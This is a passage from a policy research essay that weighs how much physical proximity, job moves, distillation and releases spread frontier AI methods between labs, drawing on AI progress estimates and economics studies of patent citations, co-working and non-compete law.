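| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The extra compute more than accounts for the gain at the frontier. Among small models, the gain comes mostly from using compute more efficiently. Minitron used about a fiftieth of the compute that Flan-UL2 did and scored slightly higher, thanks about equally to shared progress and to its developer's own methods. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others did. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A company knows all its own secrets and still gets results this uneven, so a rival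 that learns one of those secrets can't count on matching the company's best work.

This is good evidence that nobody reaches the frontier on clever methods alone, but weaker evidence about leaks between labs that are already there. The compute effect comes largely from models of very different sizes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer to each other in compute, so differences between those two must owe more to methods, data and luck. The estimates for these labs are also very imprecise. OpenAI's own methods are estimated to be worth about ten times the compute, but the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the result is consistent with no advantage at all or with one of several hundredfold. The compute figures for most closed models are outsiders' guesses. Leaving the guesses out didn't change the general pattern, but it removed most of the models that matter here.

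The formula also assumes that a method is worth the same multiple at every scale. Many methods aren't, and some of their benefit may be counted as a benefit of compute. Applying the same conversion to the regression for the 61 largest models from major developers gives a shared gain of about fiftyfold instead of 7.5-fold, though the estimate is rough because there are so few models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

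The most serious limit is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left these out because they could not count the compute such models use while they answer. With those ten included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning was the most important new method of the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that reasoning models were the cause.

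Mertens and colleagues also think technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because so much of the efficiency gain is specific to particular developers. If methods were spreading everywhere at once, the differences between companies should be smaller than the ones they found. This may count against the view that location matters little.

### What a leak is worth to a lab with less compute

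Suppose the leading lab has ten times a follower's compute and a secret method that makes its compute three times as effective. Its effective compute is then 30 times the follower's. If the method leaks, the leader still has a tenfold advantage. If the two labs had equal compute, the same leak would erase the leader's entire advantage. So the argument from compute is strongest for leaks to small or Chinese labs, and weakest for leaks between the big San Francisco labs, which a shared campus would bring together.

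A tenfold gap in compute is realistic for some of the followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

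Labs with less compute probably don't catch up through invention. They have a reason to use compute efficiently and can try risky ideas on a small scale, but testing whether a method works at a large scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

Leaks can help labs copy each other. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The essay also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other labs put effort into a problem once they know that somebody has solved it. Even so, a lab that learned a method on the day a model came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training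 runs, which suggests that what they learn from others doesn't remove the need for experiments. The big labs also copy other developers, especially those that publish their work.

The third, distillation, is the most useful. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. The smaller models reached a given score on a science test with several times less compute than they would otherwise have needed, and on a mathematics test with at least a hundred times less. The essay's rough estimate, based on what it describes as patchy evidence, is a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities. Distillation also doesn't need much data. Around 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

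Distillation has limits too. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter copy 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter copy 33.8%. A copier probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A leading lab can also keep its best model away from the public. Epoch AI concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but probably doesn't close it. Sceptics still think location matters little, because the best way to catch up requires an account with the leader's product but no contact with its staff.

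Many methods pay off mainly at large scale, which limits what a small lab could gain from overhearing a neighbour. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to describe a technique that might improve efficiency by only 1.1 times in a small training run but by 4 times in one a hundred thousand times larger. A start-up that heard about such a technique over dinner would gain almost nothing, while a frontier lab would gain the full benefit. This is a reason to worry less about small labs overhearing ideas and more about large labs doing so.

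In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training settings improved it 3.7-fold. A researcher can describe a way of filtering text in a sentence, but can't hand over the text itself in conversation, and preparing it takes a team a long time. However, the experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and data may account for a different share of the progress from the big labs' secret methods.

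### How reasoning models spread

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Several other labs had their own within months, some trained with several times less compute. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared R1 with o1-preview on a set of tests typical of the time. R1 was 12 points behind, and an updated version closed that gap in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out.

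OpenAI had the underlying technique, known inside the company as Q*, by November 2023 at the latest, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety organisation Redwood Research. By their count, OpenAI kept it secret for ten months before the release. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it.

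For ten months, OpenAI's researchers shared a region with those of its main American rivals, and no rival released anything comparable. Once the product was public, a company across the Pacific needed four months to get close. This is the best single case for the sceptics, because the release, rather than distance, seems to have mattered.

This is only one case, and the evidence is incomplete. Rivals could have heard hints early and needed most of a year to turn them into a working model, so the secret may have gotten out well before their products did. Epoch AI's essay lists gossip, job moves and reconstruction from public information as ways of copying, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the spread of reasoning models.

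A later observation by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist also supports the sceptics. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, compares each lab's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale training of reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, an advance that everybody knew in outline took about a year longer to produce these gains at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though both are in the same city.

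Others attribute Anthropic's jump to help from AI coding tools. The delay could also reflect priorities, since Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic was busy turning Claude into a coding agent while OpenAI and Google competed on reasoning tests. Either way, being near OpenAI did not make Anthropic the quickest to benefit.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The time open-weight models take to match a closed model's scores is a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread by all routes combined. When one matches, someone outside the closed model's lab has reached the same ability through some mix of invention, copying and distillation.

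By Cloutier and colleagues' count, open models matched the first closed model of each new type in about half the time they had taken for the previous type. They took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming by themselves, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

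Other recent measurements fall in a similar range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Cyberattack and defence is the dangerous capability that is easiest to test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from about half a year earlier.

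The open models are probably weaker than these figures suggest. Developers can train towards public tests, and Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may outscore it. The lag is also a poor measure of whether anyone has learned the leader's methods. Buck and Anders point out that open developers have probably relied a good deal on distillation, so a small gap in ability can hide a larger gap in algorithms. Ability matters more for the risk of cyberattacks next year, but the gap in algorithms matters more for who will build the most powerful system in five years.

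Still, it is hard to see an effect of distance in the numbers. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, was closer to the frontier than Amazon, an American company with far better access to chips. Comparing one pair of models proves little, because companies have different goals. But if being near the leading labs were a large advantage, the companies closest behind them in capability would not so often be Chinese.

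### What insiders know

Buck and Anders tried to estimate the value of inside information. They compared a job at a frontier lab, with access to everything an employee there would normally learn, with a crystal ball that shows what a well-connected outsider will know some months from now. Buck, who drafted the post, would be indifferent between the two if the crystal ball looked about two and a half months ahead. Lab employees whom Buck asked gave similar answers.

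Some people who think location matters little argue that the labs have little secret knowledge that gives them an advantage, since open models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. In their view, algorithms have historically been the least important kind of inside knowledge, and details of safety training the most important. Their few examples of secrets that mattered include the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

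The estimate supports the sceptics less than it seems to. It measures how useful inside information is for making AI safe, and a competitor trying to build a better model would value different things. Buck is also an unusually well-connected outsider, who talks to lab researchers all the time, gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, and occasionally hears what sound like leaks of important proprietary information. So the advantage of being inside is small partly because people in this circle talk. An equally able researcher in Ohio might need a crystal ball that sees further ahead. The difference between the two would be a fair measure of what location is worth, but nobody has asked such a researcher for an estimate.

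### How long a secret lasts

A secret can leak through either group of routes, and it is lost as soon as any one route succeeds. In a simple model where the routes are independent and each has a constant average leak rate, the secret's average life in months is 12 divided by the total number of leaks expected per year. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Leaks a year by routes that ignore distance | Leaks a year by talk and hiring | Average life of the secret |
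|---|---|---|---|
| Method in a released product | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| The same, with twice the talk and hiring | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 months |
| Unreleased method | 0 | 0.5 | 24 months |
| The same, with twice the talk and hiring | 0 | 1.0 | 12 months |

For a method used in a released product, doubling the rate of leaks through talk and hiring shortens the lab's secrecy by only five or six weeks, because papers, testing and distillation would usually have revealed the method first. Dispersing the labs helps little for the same reason. If moving them to separate regions halved the rate for talk and hiring to 0.25, the method would stay secret for an average of just under 7 months instead of 6.

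An unreleased method is different, because outsiders have no product to study or distil. Only one route is left, so doubling the rate of leaks through it halves the secret's expected life. Labs rarely hold a model back for two years, so a shorter period is more relevant. Over ten months, which is how long OpenAI held back its reasoning technique, the chance of a leak would be about 34% at the lower rate and 57% at the doubled rate. These figures leave out hacking, which also works on unreleased methods and doesn't depend on distance. Including it would make location matter even less.

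Nobody knows the real rates, or how much a new campus would raise the rate at which capabilities spread through talk and hiring above its current level in San Francisco. A guarded site could in principle lower that rate if its controls covered conversations between tenants. But in the model, the sceptics' argument holds only if labs release what they invent fairly soon.

For now, labs mostly release their best models soon after training them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but Buck and Anders think competition has since made such long waits hard to sustain. They expect this to change if AI systems start doing much of the research at one company. A lab confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release its best model and could use it internally instead. Buck and Anders think gossip between labs might mostly stop too, which would slow the spread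 of ideas by that route just as it became the important one.

### Whether methods now count for more

The data behind the argument from compute stop in early 2025, and there are signs of a change since then. The evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

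In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of 13 of the models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year.

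A jump that large is hard to explain by a steady increase in compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration. If so, the labs are now finding methods much more valuable than those in the Mertens data, and they have more to lose from a leak.

The jump may have more mundane explanations. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, because without it outsiders can't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem in about March 2026, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused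 compute. On that account, some of the jump came from better methods, but it was a one-off. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that the test set was small.

METR's later work also makes the finding less dramatic. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Broad measures of ability show no matching break. Anthropic has since published its own curve, in which the acceleration is less clear.

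Loss also misses much of what methods contribute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later training stage that produced reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of ability as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the loss curve that a new method can change which lab leads. Yet DeepSeek had largely matched this method four months after OpenAI released it. Those who doubt that location matters could therefore concede most of the argument from compute and still say that methods spread between labs that are far apart.

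They would have to accept that each month of secrecy is worth more than it used to be. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI systems have already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running into a shortage of compute. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, as shared progress did in the Mertens data, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.9 times the compute. Cutting the lead to 4.8 months, as in the illustration, reduces that to 1.65 times. If methods improve tenfold a year, the same cut reduces the advantage from 3.2 times the compute to 2.5 times.

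## Whether being close together spreads technical knowledge

No one has measured how much frontier labs learn from each other by being neighbours. Economists have studied the same question in other industries, where inventions leave a public record. The effect of distance is hard to separate from other factors. People who work near a rival company can talk to its staff, but they can also take a job there without moving house. Companies in the same field also often choose the same city for reasons unrelated to learning from each other.

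### The trail left by patent citations

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on and list their inventors' home towns, so researchers can check whether people who build on an idea tend to live near its source. A simple count of nearby citations would be misleading, because inventors in many fields already live close together. Kerr and Robert-Nicoud (2020) calculate in *Tech Clusters* that the San Francisco area had 2.5% of the American population but 18.4% of the country's patents between 2015 and 2018. Many citations to a patent from that area would therefore be local even if distance had no effect on what people learned.

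Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same technical class and year that had no link to the original invention. If citing patents come from the original inventor's city more often than their controls do, the concentration of the field there can't be the whole explanation.

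Suppose that 100 later patents cite a battery patent from Boston. The numbers here are invented.

| Group of 100 patents | How many come from Boston |
|---|---|
| Patents that cite the Boston battery patent | 12 |
| Other patents, from any field | 3 |
| Other patents on batteries | 7 |
| Other patents on the same narrow type of battery | 11 |

The fairer comparison is between the 12 and the 7, because Boston has many battery researchers. This leaves an excess of 5 in a hundred. Comparing the 12 with the 3 would overstate how much being in Boston matters.

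Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson applied this method to about 10,000 citations of university and company patents from 1975 and 1980. In the working-paper version, excluding organisations' citations of themselves, 4.3% of citations to the 1975 university patents came from the same metropolitan area, compared with 1.0% of the controls. For two groups of company patents, the figures were 4.5% against 1.3%, and 8.7% against 1.2%. More than nine in ten citations of the 1975 patents therefore came from outside the metropolitan area. Citations to the 1980 patents were two to six times as likely as their controls to be local. The effect was strongest in the first years after an invention and then faded, so being nearby seems mainly to have given people earlier access.

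Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005), in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, objected that the original study had matched its controls too loosely. It had used the patent office's broad classes, of which there were then about 400, rather than the more than 100,000 narrow ones. In the example, if Boston specialises in one narrow type of battery, the right comparison is with the 11, and distance explains almost nothing. When Thompson and Fox-Kean required a match at the narrowest level, the local effect within the United States disappeared.

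Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, objected that the sample came from patents granted in a single month. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, therefore repeated the test on whole years of patents. They got the same result as Thompson and Fox-Kean for 1976, but found a clear local effect for 1986, 1996 and 2006, even with the strictest matching. The effect grew over time, and California and a few other states accounted for much of the growth.

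A different kind of comparison also found a local effect. Patent examiners add citations that the inventor missed, and they have no particular reason to favour the inventor's neighbours. Thompson (2006), in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers*, compared the two kinds of citation within the same patent. American inventors' own citations were 25% more likely than the examiners' to point to a patent from the same state or metropolitan area. This is much smaller than the multiples in the original study, and probably a better guide to the size of the effect. Strict matching could also remove some of the real effect, since a narrow speciality may gather in one city partly because its members learn from each other.

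These comparisons don't show how the knowledge spread. An engineer who changes employer and later cites the old employer's patent adds as much to the local effect as one who heard about the patent in a bar.

### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, came closer to observing contact directly. They used smartphone location records from September 2016 to November 2017 and linked a phone to a company if the phone was in the company's building during at least 20 different hours in a month. Their sample included about 51,500 workers at 18,360 offices of patenting companies within 50 miles of Stanford University. They counted a meeting when workers from two companies each spent at least ten minutes in the same area, about 150 metres square, during the same half hour.

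People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so a link between meetings and citations could simply reflect an existing interest. To avoid this problem, Atkin and colleagues predicted the meetings between each pair of companies from encounters between people who worked at neighbouring businesses. Suppose two chip design companies have offices in different towns. If people from the unrelated businesses next door to each office often end up in the same restaurants, the chip companies' staff probably do too, whether or not they have anything to learn from each other. The study included only neighbours whose industries neither cited nor supplied each other, and only encounters more than five kilometres from either office.

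One study estimates that removing a quarter of the meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between companies there by about 8%. It compares pairs of companies that are equally far apart but whose staff cross paths more or less often. The estimate did not change when the study accounted for workers who had moved from one company to the other, which makes it the best available evidence that contact spreads knowledge even when nobody changes jobs. Including meetings in the analysis also reduced the separate effect of distance by nearly two thirds, so much of what earlier studies attributed to distance may reflect how often people meet.

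Atkin and colleagues got similar results from encounters during working hours and from those at nights and weekends, which they take as a sign that unplanned meetings matter. They suspect that most of these meetings are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who run into each other in a coffee queue, rather than strangers. If so, the finding is relevant to AI labs, whose researchers often know each other from earlier jobs.

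Two phones in the same block may belong to people who never spoke, although the statistical method corrects for some of this noise. Atkin and colleagues also can't tell whether a meeting taught a company something new or only led it to cite one neighbour instead of another. People in Silicon Valley have a reputation for being talkative, so the effect may be smaller in London or Beijing. Patents are also public, and anybody could have looked up most of the inventions cited, so the estimate shows how contact helps people notice and use public knowledge. Contact may have a different effect on the spread of secrets.

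### Twenty metres in a shared building

A new campus would bring people much closer together than a shared city does. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied distances this short in a five-floor building that rented offices to 251 technology start-ups between 2014 and 2017. The managers filled empty rooms from a waiting list, so start-ups didn't choose their neighbours. For each pair on the same floor, the researchers checked whether one had adopted a web technology that the other already used, such as a tool for tracking errors or visitors.

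Start-ups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt each other's technologies. The effect disappeared beyond 20 metres, and a start-up at the far end of the corridor had no more influence than one on another floor. Shared kitchens and sitting areas extended the range. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, a summary of the research, reports that start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other, by over 4 points, but only if they had access to a common area.

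Social contact seems to explain at least part of this. The building held a weekly lunch for about 250 people, and staff of neighbouring start-ups were more likely to attend the same lunches and to arrive at about the same time. Neighbours also had the most influence where there were many competing products. Roche and colleagues found no effect in categories with few options, where a newcomer hardly needs advice.

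The most relevant result for rival labs is that being close raised adoption by only 1.4 points for pairs of start-ups in the same market, compared with 3.7 points for pairs in different markets. Rivals may have guarded what they knew. They may also have had less to teach each other, since companies in the same field tend to know the same tools already. Roche and colleagues' interpretation is closer to this second explanation. They also defined a shared market very broadly, counting any two companies that both sold mainly to other businesses, so many of these pairs were not competitors.

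The study covered one building of young companies, and the technologies were products anyone could buy. People lose nothing by recommending an error tracker. The study is good evidence that people pick up practical advice from people they see every day, and that a building's layout affects whom they see. It provides little evidence about whether they would share something their employer wanted to keep to itself.

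### When rivals help each other

Engineers sometimes give competitors information that their employers consider proprietary. In 1987 the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel described this practice among American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, and called it informal know-how trading. An engineer with a production problem would ask an acquaintance at another mill, sometimes a direct rival, for help and was expected to help in return. Engineers who took advice without giving any could expect to get less in future.

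Suppose two companies, each with one secret, are considering this bargain. A secret is worth R to each company if both know it, and R + X to its inventor if the other company doesn't. If both keep quiet, each has R + X. If they trade, each has two shared secrets, worth 2R in total, so trading is better for both when R is larger than X.

Suppose two steel mills each know a different technique, such as a way to make a furnace lining last longer. Each technique might save $100,000 a year for every mill that uses it and give a mill that kept it secret only another $20,000, because one mill's costs hardly affect the price of steel. Trading then leaves each mill with $200,000 a year instead of $120,000. Now suppose two frontier labs each have a different training method, worth $100 million to each lab when both have it and another $400 million to a lab that has it alone, because customers go to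 whoever has the best model. Trading would leave each lab with $200 million instead of $500 million, so a lab that understood this would not allow it.

But the decision is often made by an employee, whose interests differ from the lab's. Researchers who own shares in their lab usually lose very little when it loses an exclusive method. With the invented figures above, someone who owned a hundredth of one percent of the company would lose about $30,000 in the trade, or $40,000 by giving the secret away for nothing. A friendship or a reputation as someone worth talking to could be worth more to them. Confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal give employees a strong personal reason to keep the secret, at least where the employer could find out.

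Researchers are therefore most likely to keep trading small tips. A warning that a library has a bug, or that a published technique doesn't work well on large models, helps the listener and does the speaker's employer little harm. An employee who explains the main method behind an unreleased model knows that this is different. But researchers can exchange small tips for years without feeling that they have betrayed anyone, and those tips can add up to something valuable.

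Being close together supports this kind of trade, which relies on repeated contact. People who expect to meet again have a reason to return a favour. Atkin and colleagues knew of no evidence that people commonly demand payment for what they pass on in chance meetings, but they had no data on what people said and could not rule it out.

### Whether clusters speed up the frontier itself

Clustering could also make researchers more productive. In 2021 the economist Enrico Moretti found that inventors produce more when they work in a city with many other inventors in their field. If clustering does the same for AI researchers, it would help the leading lab develop dangerous capabilities sooner, as well as spreading them faster to the other labs.

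Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, tested whether the city was responsible. They linked patents to the job histories of more than 500,000 inventors, so they could also see the years in which someone had a job but produced no patents. When they followed Moretti's approach, they found a similar result. An inventor's output, with each patent weighted by how often others cited it, rose by about 2.4% when there were 10% more inventors in the same field and city.

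Jin and colleagues then estimated the effect of coworkers separately from the effect of inventors at other companies in the city, and accounted for lasting differences between companies and between individuals. The estimated effect of the city became slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of coworkers remained, and a company with 10% more inventors got about 2.2% more from each of them. They conclude that clusters look productive mostly because productive companies and people gather in them.

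This would reassure anyone worried that a cluster of separate labs speeds up the frontier, but it isn't conclusive. Jin and colleagues could match only a third of inventors to a job history. They also held company size constant, which may hide a real benefit of clusters, because a company in San Francisco may be larger partly because it can hire more good inventors there. They acknowledge that cities may help in other ways, for instance by offering a larger pool of skilled workers. There is also some evidence that conversation does help invention. Atkin and colleagues cite work by Andrews on Prohibition, which reached American counties at different times. Inventive activity declined where it took effect, and Andrews argues that this was because people no longer talked in bars.

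If Jin and colleagues' result holds for AI research, merging labs would speed up frontier research more than moving them closer together would. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of inventors in a company raises each inventor's output by about 15%, or by about 10% if the company's other staff also double. A joint project meant to slow the race could therefore make its own researchers faster, though its managers would still decide how to use the extra speed.

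The two sets of findings are compatible, because contact between companies may affect who learns what, and how soon, without adding much to the total number of inventions. If so, clustering would mainly shorten the leader's lead over its neighbours, and would do less to help the leader reach a given capability sooner.

### How far remote contact has replaced meetings

Kwon and colleagues found that the local effect in patents grew during the decades when email and the web spread. This suggests that the older evidence on distance may still be relevant, even though researchers can now message anyone and many of the companies that follow the frontier most closely are in China. They note that other research points the other way. For example, one study of economics and finance articles found that the local advantage leading American universities gave their staff shrank between 1970 and 2001. AI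 research has similar habits of open publication, though labs choose which work to publish.

Proximity can matter a good deal even when most knowledge comes from further away. In Jin and colleagues' data, the average patent received 7.4 citations, including about 0.7 from other companies in the same city and 5.5 from companies elsewhere.

Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, divided the United States into 722 local job markets, identified those that had produced many AI papers and patents before 2007, and followed online job advertisements until 2019. For every additional 200 kilometres between a market and the nearest such hotspot, AI jobs grew 17% more slowly as a share of all advertised jobs. For software developers, the figure was 27%. Distance from sources of AI papers mattered two to four times as much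 as distance from sources of AI patents, even though anyone can read the papers.

The details suggest that people did not have to meet in order to learn AI. Places with quick travel to the hotspot did no better than equally distant places with slow travel, and time zones made no difference. If people learned mainly through visits and calls, both travel time and time zones should have mattered. State borders explained about a fifth of the effect, perhaps because Americans are much more willing to move within their state than out of it. Hunt and colleagues think this may limit the movement of people with tacit knowledge. Their study also measures how fast ordinary employers took up AI, which is very different from how fast one frontier lab learns another's methods.

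Remote contact may sustain relationships better than it starts them. Hunt and colleagues cite research by Catalini on a Paris university that had to move its laboratories around the campus. Collaborations survived when the partners were moved apart, while laboratories that became neighbours began to work together much more often. Two researchers who met in San Francisco can therefore keep exchanging ideas after one of them moves to Seattle. Dispersing the AI labs would reduce leaks slowly, because it would mostly prevent new friendships and leave existing ones in place.

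Working from home has a modest effect. Atkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of Silicon Valley's office workers permanently worked from home but still lived in the area, meetings would fall by about 17% and citations by about 5%. The data in all these studies end by 2019, so they don't cover the pandemic's lasting move to video calls and group chats.

### What carries over to AI labs

Frontier labs patent few of their core methods and restrict what their staff may say about them. Both facts make this research harder to apply, but they affect the estimates differently.

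Restrictions on what staff can say reduce how much leaks in a typical meeting, but not necessarily the proportion by which leaks grow when meetings become more frequent. If meeting twice as often doubles the leaks, the increase is still smaller for a careful lab because it started from a lower level. Clustering could therefore harm a lab with undisciplined staff without harming one whose staff are disciplined.

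Secrecy also removes other ways of learning. Someone who never meets the inventor of a patented device can read about it in a database, which helps explain why meetings have only a weak effect on citations. Atkin and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in meetings raises citations by about 0.27%. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the meetings between two companies would raise citations between them by about 19% (0.27 × ln 2). Conversation may be one of very few ways to learn an unpublished method that no product reveals, so leaks could rise almost in proportion to meetings.

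These two possibilities give a rough range for the earlier example, which supposed that an unreleased method stays secret for 24 months on average and that leaks through talk and hiring would double. If a campus doubled meetings and leaks responded as weakly as citations do, the average would fall only to about 20 months. If leaks rose in full proportion to meetings, it would fall to 12. A campus would probably not double meetings between researchers who already share a city and a social circle, so the real change should be smaller in both cases. It would also depend on the building, because the start-up evidence suggests that a shared kitchen or canteen matters more than a shared address. The managers of a guarded site could give each lab its own kitchen or canteen.

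Wider dispersal is harder to judge. In a related exercise, Atkin and colleagues estimated what would happen if the 20 most-cited organisations left Silicon Valley and their contact with everyone who stayed fell to the level of the most weakly connected pairs there. Citations to them by others in the area would fall by 8% on average, by less than 1% for Apple and by more than 30% for Stanford. The average is modest for such a drastic change, but the range suggests that the effect would depend heavily on which labs moved and how much their staff now mix with others. Labs in separate regions might have even less contact than the exercise assumed, and so see a larger drop.

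None of these studies measures leaks in months, which is how AI labs measure a lead. The citations that Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson collected came on average four to eight years after the original patent, and an AI method can be obsolete by then. But they also found that the local advantage is largest early on. This suggests that a neighbour's head start matters most when a method is new, which is also when a lab most wants to keep it to itself.

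## What job moves and non-compete law do to the spread of knowledge

Some of what looks like an effect of distance may be due to employment law. Only some states and countries let an employer forbid a departing engineer to join a rival across town. Legislatures and judges have changed non-compete rules many times while the companies stayed where they were, so economists can use those changes to study job moves separately from location.

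### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s the technology companies along Route 128, the ring road around Boston, were serious competitors to Silicon Valley, but by the 1990s they had fallen well behind. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson suggested in 1999 that an important reason was that Massachusetts enforced non-competes and California didn't. A Californian engineer with a good idea could take it to a rival or start a company. Employers lost knowledge when their own people left, but they also gained when people left other companies, and the region benefited overall.

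California adopted its ban on non-competes in 1872, as the economics blog Conversable Economist points out, so nobody chose it to suit the computer industry. This rules out one form of reverse causation but leaves many other differences between the two regions.

In 2006 the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer measured how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. Men in Silicon Valley did so more often than men in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as men in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that something about the state mattered more than anything specific to Silicon Valley. Outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans. Non-compete law seems to matter mainly in industries where companies compete hard for people with up-to-date knowledge, and frontier AI is one of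 them.

Michigan provides a cleaner test because the law there changed, apparently by accident. In 1985 the legislature rewrote the state's antitrust law and repealed an old ban on non-competes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in patent records that inventors changed employers less often after the repeal. Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) note in *Innovation through Labor Mobility* that the decline was greatest among inventors with skills specific to one firm. The equivalent at an AI lab would be someone who knows how that lab trains its models.

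Later research by Marx and others found that inventors also became more likely to leave Michigan. A state that enforces non-competes to protect its companies' secrets may therefore lose some of the people who know them.

Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found that these workers' job mobility rose by 11%. Hawaii has few technology companies to move between, so a similar ban might have a larger effect in a dense cluster.

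### What happens to research when people can't leave

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) covers the whole country. It uses a database of every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014, with scores for how easily employers could enforce non-compete agreements. Most changes came from court rulings that set a precedent. The paper tracks patenting in each state before and after its first change.

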